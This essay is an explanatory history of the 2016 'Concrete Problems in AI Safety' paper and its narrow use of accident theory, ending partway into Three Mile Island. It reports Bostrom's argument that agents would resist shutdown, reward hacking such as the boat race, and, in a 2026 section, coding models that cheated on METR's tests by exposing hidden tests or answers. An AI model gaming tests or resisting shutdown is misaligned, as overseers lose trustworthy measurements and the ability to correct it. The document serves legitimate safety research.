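# The 2016 recasting of AI risk as machine learning accidents, and its limited use of accident theory

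## How AI risk was discussed before 2016

AI safety is the field of research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and other machine learning researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out an agenda for the field in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about "accidents", by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a learning system. Their agenda drew little on the work of sociologists and safety engineers, who had studied accidents in nuclear plants and spaceflight for decades and had traced many of them to the organizations in charge and to the way the parts of a system interact.

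Readers need to know roughly how a learning system works, and what people were arguing about in 2014 and 2015, to understand why researchers chose the word "accident" in 2016 and what they wanted to move away from.

### How a machine learns from a score

A machine learning system gets most of its rules from data, unlike an ordinary program, whose rules are written by a programmer. The programmer supplies a model and an objective function. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The objective function is a formula that scores the system's performance as a single number. Training means repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve that score.

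Take a robot vacuum cleaner that has to recognize dirt through a camera. Its makers collect thousands of photographs of floors and label each one "dirty" or "clean". The model guesses, the objective function measures how far the guesses are from the labels, and the training procedure nudges the parameters in whatever direction makes the error smaller. With parameters $\theta$, photographs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the procedure looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes

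$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's guess and $\ell$ is the size of the error. Researchers call this supervised learning, because a correct answer accompanies every example. The formula covers only the photographs in the collection. If the makers photographed nothing but wooden floors, a low error gives them little reason to trust the robot on carpet.

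Steering the robot is a different problem, because nobody can label the right movement for every moment of the day. The makers use reinforcement learning for this, treating the robot as an agent that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The objective is the total reward over time, $R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$. The agent tries out movements, partly at random, and training makes the ones that led to high totals more likely. The makers write the reward function, the formula that scores the robot's actions, and leave the method of cleaning to the training.

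*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) uses an example from Russell's own textbook, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for each gram of dirt it picks up. If the robot can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. If each gram earns one point, a robot that cleans up 50 grams of dirt and stops earns only 50 points. A robot that tips out the 50 grams and collects them again every ten minutes earns another 300 points an hour for as long as its battery lasts. Every part of the robot works, but its makers should have rewarded it for the cleanliness of the floor.

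### Bostrom's argument about a much more capable agent

A misbehaving vacuum cleaner is a nuisance, and its owner can switch it off. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would follow if the machine were far more intelligent than its owner. He considers a programmer who wants to give this machine a worthwhile final goal, such as human happiness. The programmer must define happiness in a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The definition must consist of instructions to a computer, and nobody knows how to write them. Bostrom adds that justice, freedom or ecological balance would raise similar difficulties.

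A goal that only approximates what the programmer wants can lead to what Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation", in which the system does what the programmer asked in a way the programmer never considered. John Danaher worked through the best-known case in a 2014 exposition for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If the programmer forbids interference with the muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the programmer asks for happiness instead, the machine puts electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres. Each fix blocks one method but leaves others available, much as a ban on dumping dirt would leave the vacuum cleaner free to find another way to increase its count.

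Two further claims support the argument that a badly worded goal could lead to catastrophe. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily share human aims. The second is that almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and controls plenty of resources, so even an agent with a harmless-sounding goal would have reason to resist shutdown and take more than its share of resources. In Bostrom's example, a machine that only wants to prove a mathematical conjecture converts the planet into computers.

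The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* identifies two features of such failures that matter for any comparison with other dangerous technologies. The failures can happen only after engineers have succeeded in building an agent more competent than any before it, and they leave no chance to try again. Bridge builders and aircraft makers have learned a good deal from wreckage, but on Bostrom's account the makers of a superintelligence could not count on doing the same.

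The book became a best-seller. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The Financial Times quoted both in *Artificial intelligence* (2016). The field of AI risk research was tiny. When GiveWell surveyed it in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the two main institutes, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Musk had just given $10 million to a third body, the Future of Life Institute, to pass on to researchers.

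### The open letter and its research priorities

The Future of Life Institute brought AI risk into mainstream computer science with a conference on the future of AI and an open letter, which it announced afterwards, on 11 January 2015. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. It calls for research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and explains this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention superintelligence. More than 8,000 people signed it, including Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two leading neural network researchers, as well as Bostrom and the founders of DeepMind. Two graduate students who signed, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, helped write the 2016 paper.

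The letter came with a longer document, the one by Russell and colleagues that contains the vacuum cleaner. It is broad. The short-term half starts with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy before it reaches computer science, where it sorts the ways in which a system can disappoint its makers under four headings:

- verification, or whether they built the system right;
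- validity, or whether they built the right system;
- security against manipulation by outsiders;
- control, or whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

The difference between verification and validity is the most useful idea in the document. A proof about an agent's design has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". Even if the proof is correct, the agent can still do harm. The assumptions $\phi$ may be false where the agent is used, for example if the proof assumes hard floors and the house has carpets. The requirements $\psi$ may also be wrong, as "collect as much dirt as possible" was. No proof can rule out wrong requirements, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check $\psi$ against.

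The long-term half applies the same headings to much more capable systems and restates Bostrom's concerns more drily. Capable agents may try to manipulate or take over their reward signal. An agent pursuing a task also has a reason to avoid being switched off, so Russell and colleagues want research on "corrigible" systems, which do not avoid shutdown or correction. They justify this long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, arguing that a modest investment makes sense as long as the probability of building such systems is non-negligible.

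The letter calls the research interdisciplinary "by necessity" and names economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods. It does not name safety engineering or the sociology of accidents, an omission that foreshadows the limited use of accident theory in 2016. The document comes closest to these fields in its short-term remarks on control, which cover how a vehicle should hand over between automatic driving and a human, and how to divide tasks within teams of people and computers. Safety researchers had long studied this kind of question. The document otherwise discusses the firms and armies that would build and run the machines under law and ethics, mostly as parties that might be liable, and hardly mentions them in the part about why systems fail.

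### Steinhardt's two kinds of engineering

Later in 2015, Steinhardt, one of the letter's signatories, tried to separate the ordinary part of the problem from the unusual part in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015). He concluded that AI deserves the same engineering care as a bridge, even in the short term, and tentatively that it deserves more.

Steinhardt complained that machine learning did not yet meet the standard of bridge building. Its practitioners wrote good software, but the models the software produced had four weaknesses. They were opaque, because they had hundreds of thousands of parameters and nobody could easily say why a model made a given prediction. They were monolithic, so engineers could not change one part without disturbing the rest. They were also fragile. A program for recognizing names in text was 92% accurate on one collection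 and 58% on another that looked much the same. Finally, nobody could say in advance under what conditions a model would work in a new situation. Steinhardt thought that few machine learning researchers would dispute any of this, but that very few were working on it.

For the second question, Steinhardt set the threshold at harm to a large fraction of the world's population. He considered a system that hurts a few people a matter of legal liability and perhaps no reason for a major effort. Safety engineers, by contrast, treat accidents with a few victims as a main source of evidence about larger ones. Steinhardt listed cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, opaque systems in finance and government, and "mis-optimization" (a powerful system with too narrow a goal). He granted that each seemed unlikely individually, but argued that so many "near-misses" may point to some underlying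 principle that makes AI risky. Safety engineers at an airline or a chemical plant use that term for events that happened and almost caused a loss, whereas Steinhardt used it for scenarios.

He also gave reasons why AI might be harder to control than a bridge. A bridge has to do a few things, chiefly stay up, and engineers can reduce these to measurable properties such as tensile strength. An AI system would have a great many tasks in an open-ended world, and it might learn so quickly that trial and error would come too late. His most fundamental reason was that experience corrects a machine's false beliefs but not its mistaken goals. A robot that believes there is no wall ahead will find out when it hits the wall, but the robot that counts grams can go on dumping and collecting for years without encountering any evidence that grams were the wrong thing to count. Better training methods would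 therefore tend to improve a system's abilities faster than its goals.

### The complaint that it was all speculation

Some people doubted that such a problem existed. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Ernest Davis reviewed Bostrom's book as a computer scientist. He praised its survey of the routes to machine intelligence but rejected most of what followed. He observed that Bostrom gives neither a date nor a probability for his catastrophe, though the tone suggests a probability of at least one half. Davis objected that the argument treats intelligence as a quantity on a single scale, about which one can write differential equations, and is much weaker without that simplification. In his view, a machine that runs ten times as fast as another only saves time. He also argued that more intelligence does not automatically mean more power, and that a superintelligence might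 have no more power over humans than an elephant has over a mouse.

Davis and Steinhardt disagree about values. Davis held that teaching a machine ordinary ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. A machine clever enough to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he saw no technical difficulty in then getting it to comply. Steinhardt's argument about lopsidedness responds to that last step. What the owner wants is a fact about the world, and a system can learn it while its reward function still counts grams. Davis's argument has a gap here because it assumes the disputed link between knowledge and motive. His practical advice is harder to dismiss. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs in charge of power grids and nuclear weapons, and an off switch that the machine cannot reach.

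MIRI replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims, since Bostrom never wrote that general intelligence would be easy to build or would confer omnipotence. The correction seems fair, but it doesn't address the separate complaint about the lack of a date and a probability.

Baum (2016) reported that many people in AI had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it a distraction from the problems of existing systems, such as automated racial and gender bias.

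Amodei and colleagues took up the objection in a milder form. They cite Davis and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher who had also written on Bostrom's book, for the view that extreme scenarios lead to speculative discussions that lack precision. Davis never uses the word "speculative", and he was willing to consider restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. The summary suited Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to keep the worry about wrong objectives and drop superintelligence. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) announced the paper to the public and remarked that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

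### One word, several meanings

"Accident" sounded sober by comparison and was already familiar, but in everyday speech it can suggest that nobody intended the outcome, that nobody is to blame, or that something broke. Only the first is clearly true of the vacuum cleaner. Nobody meant it to circle over the same heap of dirt, but no part of it is broken, and one could reasonably blame whoever wrote the reward function. Russell and colleagues seem to have noticed this difficulty, since they put "accidental" in quotation marks when they asked whether autonomous weapons might cause accidental wars.

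Machine learning and safety science define "accident" differently. In machine learning after 2016, an accident is unintended harm that a system does because its designers chose a wrong objective, trained it carelessly or made some other mistake in building it. In safety science, an accident is an event that causes a defined loss, whatever its cause and whether or not any part failed, so an investigator may trace it to a line of code or to the staffing of the night shift.

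## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", June 2016

Six people wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They reviewed earlier work, described five research problems and proposed experiments on each, but reported no experiments of their own. They used the word "accident" for the kind of harm that all five problems can lead to.

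### Three definitions of an accident

Amodei and colleagues define "accident" in three ways. In the abstract and conclusion, an accident is "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world ...". The introduction narrows poor design to mistakes in the machine learning itself, such as a wrong objective function. The overview of the problems gives a looser definition, in which a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results".

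The first two definitions of "accident" include an error by the designer. The third does not mention an error, but it compares the outcome with what the designer intended, and Amodei and colleagues then immediately sort such cases by the step at which the design went wrong.

Suppose an office-cleaning robot has a sound objective function and thorough training, but the firm that runs it cancels the maintenance contract. A bumper sensor wears out, and the robot knocks a visitor down the stairs. A safety engineer would call this an accident because someone got hurt, and would want to know why the firm cancelled the contract. Under the first two definitions, it is an accident only if the investigator also finds a design flaw, such as the robot's failure to notice its dead sensor. Under the third, it probably counts as an accident, but it fits none of the paper's categories. The definition in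 the introduction is too narrow for "poor design" to include maintenance contracts.

This usage has lasted. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected accidents "arising from misspecified or misinterpreted instructions" to increase as assistants became more autonomous, but they proposed a broader remedy that includes the responsibilities of users, developers and society.

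### Where in the process things go wrong

In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei explained to Seth Baum how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts its problems. When a learning system does something its makers dislike, he said, it helps to ask exactly where in the process things went wrong. The paper identifies three such places and illustrates each problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Where things go wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
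|---|---|---|
| The objective function is wrong | Side effects | Knock over a vase because this saves time |
| The objective function is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its camera, because it earns reward for seeing no mess |
| The right objective costs too much to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it cannot keep asking who owns what |
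| The learning is faulty | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| The learning is faulty | Distributional shift | Use factory chemicals in an office, or wash the office pet with soap |

The distinction matters to an engineer because the remedies differ. If the learning is at fault, more data may fix the problem, but more data does not correct a wrong objective, as Steinhardt argued in 2015.

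Scalable oversight is the middle case. The robot could ask a person about every object it finds, but Amodei remarked that nobody would buy a robot that asks questions every two minutes. It has to rely on clues that are easier to get, and these can be subtle. A concert ticket, for example, is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after. Amodei and colleagues suggest training agents that see their reward in only a small share of episodes, while the makers judge them on every episode. As a first experiment, they propose showing an agent its reward in a random 10% of attempts at a simple balancing task, to see whether it still learns nearly as fast.

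Safe exploration is a problem because a learner must sometimes try actions that look worse than the ones it knows. Builders of robot helicopters handle this with a hand-written rule that makes the machine climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when the designers know everything that can go wrong. The designers of an agent that runs a power grid probably don't, so the paper discusses more general methods, such as exploring in a simulator or only in situations from which the agent can recover.

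This sorting also limits what the paper covers. It covers the process from when a designer writes down an objective to when the trained system receives new data. It leaves out decisions about whether to build the robot, how long to test it and who should watch it at work.

### Side effects and the price of a vase

Suppose the robot has to deliver a box to the other side of a room. Delivery earns 10 points and each step costs 1. The direct path takes 4 steps and runs through a vase, and the path round the vase takes 6. The robot can therefore earn

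$$10 - 4 = 6 \text{ points through the vase, or } 10 - 6 = 4 \text{ points round it.}$$

Training will favour the direct path. The makers can add a penalty $c$ for breaking the vase, which lowers the direct path's score to $6 - c$. The robot then goes round only if $6 - c < 4$, so $c$ must be greater than 2. If the makers set the penalty at 1, the robot will still break the vase. Anything they forgot has a penalty of zero, so the robot will break it to save even a single step.

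Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every object worth protecting, so they look for a general penalty on change. The simplest one they consider is the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the environment's current state $s_i$ and its initial state $s_0$. Suppose every broken or displaced object other than the box adds 1 to this distance, and the robot loses 3 points per unit when it finishes. The direct path, which breaks the vase, now earns 3 points, while the detour still earns 4, so the robot takes the detour. The same penalty would also protect a lamp that nobody had thought to list.

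Suppose an office worker moves a chair while the robot is busy. The distance from the starting state rises by 1, and the robot stands to lose 3 points. If it can put the chair back in 2 extra steps, it loses only 2 points. If she keeps moving the chair, the robot may earn more by blocking her way. Because the penalty counts every departure from the starting state, whoever caused it, a robot trained on it would resist all change, including changes that the people in the office want.

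A better version penalizes the distance between the state that the robot's actions lead to and the state that would have resulted if it had stood still. Amodei and colleagues write $\pi_{null}$ for the policy of standing still, where a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The chair has moved in both cases, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The vase still adds 3 points because it is broken only under the robot's own policy.

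The baseline and the measure of distance are both still difficult to choose. Doing nothing is not always passive, for example when stopping halfway through carrying something heavy, so the makers could instead use as the baseline a cautious policy that they know to be safe, even if it is slow. The measure of distance depends on how they describe the room, since a spinning fan can be either an unchanging feature of it or a constant change. The makers no longer have to list vases, but they have to decide what counts as a change, which requires much of the same judgement.

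Amodei and colleagues also consider penalizing an agent's power to affect its surroundings, so that the robot would not take a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of this power, called empowerment, is how much information an agent's choice of actions can carry about the future. They note that it measures the wrong thing. A button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not. A crude penalty could even lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

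"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds that no such penalty would replace extensive testing, or careful thought by designers about how each system might fail. The paper gives this work one sentence, though safety engineers spend much of their working lives on it.

### Reward hacking and the boat race

An agent that hacks its reward scores well but may leave its task undone, unlike a robot that breaks a vase while delivering a box. In 2016 most examples of reward hacking were imaginary or came from outside reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

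Six months later OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), written by Jack Clark and Amodei, supplied the example that later papers usually cite. Clark and Amodei had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that they should finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after being knocked over, and circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

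Google DeepMind (2020) explained the failure in terms of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because the final reward alone comes too rarely to learn from. These small rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that every position has a value, and the agent gains points when it moves to a higher value and loses them when it returns. A full circle then earns it roughly nothing, whereas the CoastRunners targets give points again on every lap.

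More careful scoring would have prevented this particular hack, but care has limits. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* considers pairs of reward functions, one for what the designer wants and one for what the agent actually receives. A pair is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the second while lowering the first. The paper proves that, over the full range of policies, including those that choose partly at random, two functions that do not rank all policies in the same order are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. Useful unhackable pairs do exist if the agent can choose only among a limited set of policies.

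The boat race hardly qualifies as an accident by either definition. Clark and Amodei called it harmless and amusing, and nobody lost anything. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, nevertheless lists it, with "AI" as the main cause and "Unintentional" under intent. Clark and Amodei give a more informative account, in which people at OpenAI picked a score that the game happened to provide and assumed it measured what they cared about.

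### General causes inside machine learning

It would be easy to blame the person who picked the score. Amodei and colleagues consider the view that each bad objective function merely shows the incompetence of its designer, and they reject it. So many reward hacks in such different systems suggest to them that general causes make good objectives hard to choose. They list six:

- The agent can observe its goal only in part. The robot knows the office through a camera, so its makers reward it for what the camera shows.
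- The system is complicated. A larger program has more bugs, and an agent with more strategies has more ways to exploit them.
- The reward refers to an abstract idea such as "clean". A neural network may have to learn this idea, and the right input can fool it.
- A measure that usually goes with success stops doing so once an agent optimizes it, which economists call Goodhart's law. If the robot earns points for the bleach it uses, it can pour bleach down the drain.
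- The objective feeds on itself. An advertising program that prints popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still.
- The reward exists somewhere in the physical world, in a sensor or a chip, and a capable agent could tamper with it. If a person gives the reward, the agent may gain by coercing that person.

Accident researchers had also long refused to stop at one individual's mistake, and they looked for further causes in the organization around that person. All six causes on this list are properties of the agent, its reward or its environment. They explain why a competent designer can choose a poor objective, but they leave out the designer's deadline, employer and colleagues.

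Such questions could begin with the boat race. Clark and Amodei wrote that developers frequently end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because what they want is hard to capture. Ease of measurement depends on the task and on how much time and money a laboratory will spend on a better measure. The CoastRunners score cost OpenAI nothing, and it was a reasonable choice for a video game that was one of several in an internal benchmark. A firm choosing the measure for a hospital or a power grid has to decide how much more to spend, and who may object if the measure looks doubtful.

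### Cheating by coding agents in 2026

Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. By 2026 it was common enough among coding agents to make measurements of their abilities unreliable.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that tests advanced AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the testers do this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other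 public model that METR had tested in the same setup. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests for its answer, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how the testers scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
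|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Its testers judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest figure probably reflects loopholes more than ability. They also warned that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication. According to METR, this review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not change the conclusions.

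The models receive no reward during such a test, so if this is reward hacking, the objective function shaped the behavior earlier, in training. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) offers a similar explanation. Developers train coding models on real software projects and reward them when the program passes its tests, and in some of these training environments the answer is available to the model. Gui gave models hard problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still looked for it. They searched the project's history for a later correction, then the underlying storage of the version-control system, then the whole file system for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui concludes that the models had learned a shortcut in training and that the searching is no sign of intelligence. This fits the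 evidence, but confirming it would require training similar models with and without the leaks and comparing them.

Exploit rates also differ considerably between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all older than GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with no recorded exploits, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and had an exploit rate of 0.9%. A more capable model therefore need not hack more than a weaker one, at least on these tasks, and developers' training choices may account for part of the difference.

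METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing what it found, and not training the model to make its written reasoning look better. A future model that seemed to behave much better might worry METR more, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. All three practices are things a company does, and none of the general causes on the 2016 list relates to them.

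### Distributional shift and an assumption nobody can test

Distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective function is correct. Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the distribution the system encounters in use. They want the system to perform well on $p^*$ most of the time and to detect when it is performing badly. Developers typically have plenty of labelled examples from $p_0$ but few or none from $p^*$.

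Suppose the makers of the dirt-recognizing vacuum cleaner took 90% of their photographs on wooden floors and 10% on carpet. The trained model gets 2% of the wooden floors wrong and 20% of the carpets, which makes 3.8% overall. In a house where half the floors are carpet, its error rate will be 11%. The makers can work this out without labelling any new photographs. They give each of their old ones the weight

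$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

where $x$ is the picture. Each carpet counts 5 times (0.5 divided by 0.1) and each wooden floor about 0.56 times (0.5 divided by 0.9), and the weighted error comes to 11%. They can also train the model again with these weights. The method breaks down when the two distributions are far apart. If only one photograph in a thousand showed carpet, each would count 500 times, and a few odd pictures could ruin the estimate.

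All this rests on the covariate shift assumption,

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the label, "dirty" or "clean". In words, the mix of floors may change, but a given picture is as likely to mean dirt in the new house as it was in the old photographs. That can easily be false. In the training pictures dark specks on a pale floor were crumbs. The new house may have terrazzo, a pale stone with dark chips in it. The picture is nearly the same and the right label is the opposite.

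To test the assumption, the makers would have to compare labels from the new house with the old ones, but they have no labels from the new house. The pictures alone cannot help, because they look the same as before. The vacuum cleaner would scrub the clean stone for hours, highly confident in its classification. Amodei and colleagues consider this a particular problem for safety, since the system may fail without anyone noticing.

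Other assumptions are easier to check. The makers might assume that the share of dirty floors has changed but that dirty and clean floors each look the same as before. The new pictures should then be some mixture of the two old kinds, which the makers can test without labels. But they need a good model of what floors look like, and such methods do badly when that model is wrong.

In his conversation with Baum, Amodei gave the real example of Google's photo software labelling people of colour as gorillas. He blamed the classifier and its training data, which mostly showed white people, and said that the software should have recognized an unfamiliar kind of picture and been careful about labelling it. That is a sensible demand on the software, but it leaves open how the training photographs came to be so one-sided and why nobody at Google caught the error before customers did.

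### What the authors wanted from the word

Amodei told Baum that he had been reading two kinds of literature. One was technical papers on particular failures, scattered across machine learning, often tied to a single application and written before the recent advances in neural networks. The other was work by Bostrom, and by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, on machines more intelligent than people. He found the second kind thought-provoking but believed researchers should, for now, keep to the kinds of system people were already building, and he wanted something between the two kinds of literature.

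"Accident" suited this purpose because it did not depend on extreme scenarios. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". To study side effects, they propose a simulated room in which an agent pushes a block among vases. The obstacles are in new places each time, so the agent has to learn to avoid breakage in general and not just the position of one vase. A graduate student could set this up. Amodei put great weight on what he called the empirical feedback loop, in which researchers guess at a problem, test the guess, find it partly right and try again. He thought the field would make progress on the distant dangers in the same way.

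Dario Amodei did not dismiss the dangers in Bostrom's scenarios. He thought they were much the same problems in a far more powerful system, and he described his disagreement with the people who worried about them as tactical. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) records the same view, that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems and that people can do it in the same way as any other machine learning.

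By Amodei's account, the paper was very well received. Newspapers praised Google for being practical. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had publicly played down the long-term risks, said these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, because they couldn't see what a researcher was supposed to do about superintelligence. Amodei was hardly a neutral judge of his own paper's reception, but Etzioni's remark supports him. Researchers could work on the vase problem whether they found Bostrom's book absurd or deeply worrying.

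Requiring problems to be ready for experiment on current systems tends to favor problems about objectives, data and training. Researchers can repeatedly test whether a simulated robot knocks over a vase, but they cannot rerun a company to see when its managers ignore a warning. Nothing suggests that Amodei and colleagues meant to exclude other kinds of problems. Olah described the five problems as minor issues at the time that would matter for future systems. With no large accidents to investigate, a list of possible ones was perhaps the natural place to start.

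### Related efforts

The "Related Efforts" section near the end of the paper lists other communities that had thought about AI safety. It starts with researchers on cyber-physical systems, meaning computer systems that control physical equipment. These researchers had mathematically verified the collision-avoidance system that American aircraft use, but their methods often cannot be applied to modern machine learning. The section then covers the futurists at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, whose work the paper calls more philosophical, and earlier appeals for safety research, including the 2015 open letter and a 1994 paper on Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people. It ends with the neighbouring topics of privacy, fairness, security, transparency, policy and "abuse". Abuse here means using machine learning to attack people, so the paper already distinguishes accidents from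 misuse.

The section leaves out sociologists of accidents and engineers who study how organizations manage hazards. None of the main accident theorists appear in the bibliography of 170 works. The bibliography includes a handbook chapter on economic sociology, but the paper cites it for a statistical technique. The source closest to the daily running of a large system is a 2014 paper by Sculley and colleagues on why machine learning software is expensive to maintain. Amodei and colleagues use it to argue that such software should come with clear guarantees about when it works.

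Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, applied the original paper's categories to real failures. One was a crash on 7 May 2016, about six weeks before the paper appeared, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Journalists concentrated on the software's failure to distinguish the white side of the lorry from the sky, a perception failure that distributional shift might well cover. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes, also cited the driver's overreliance on automation. He could have overridden the system at any moment, but Tesla's method of checking for his hands on the steering wheel did not keep him attentive.

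In Raji and Dobbe's medical case, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. The system worked from official guidelines and journal articles instead of the experience of actual patients. According to Raji and Dobbe, IBM made this substitution because privacy law kept it from the patients' records. The case resembles scalable oversight because the system relied on a substitute that was easier to obtain, but a more efficient way of asking doctors for feedback would not have given IBM access to the records.

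Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute such failures to a technical malfunction, but their evidence is a handful of cases they picked themselves, which cannot show how often this happens. Tesla's steering-wheel check was poorly designed, as a defender of the 2016 paper could fairly point out, but the flaw was not in the objective function or the training. Investigators found it by looking at how drivers behave after many uneventful hours with a system that seems not to need them.

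## Three Mile Island and Challenger: what organizational accident theory says

Investigators were asking why people trust a failing machine long before the Tesla crash, and sociologists and engineers built several theories on the answers. Much of their work goes back to two American accidents, the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a guide to this literature, Saleh, Marais and colleagues (2010) called it "extensive but fragmented". Its main theorists disagree about whether such accidents are avoidable, whether backups help, and even what an accident is.

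### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania heated water under such high pressure that it could not boil. This water ran in a closed loop past the fuel and then through steam generators, where it boiled the water in a second loop to make steam for the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the second loop stopped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny of Dartmouth College, thought water had probably leaked into the air lines that worked some of the valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before, and the company that ran the plant had not fixed it.

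The first loop could no longer shed its heat. Its pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and after eight seconds the reactor shut itself down, all as the designers had intended. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the loop lost about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of its capacity. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and it can melt if water no longer covers it.

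The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve, but they didn't know about the leak. A light on their panel showed that the electric power used to open the first valve was off, and they took this to mean the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. One operator, Craig Faust, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

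The operators also could not see how much water covered the fuel. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant had no gauge for this because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators went by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling loop. Once the water in the reactor began to boil, steam pushed water into this tank, so the level there rose while the reactor emptied. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned in training never to let the loop fill completely, so they shut down one pump and throttled the other. Over half of the core melted, though the building around it kept in nearly all the radiation.

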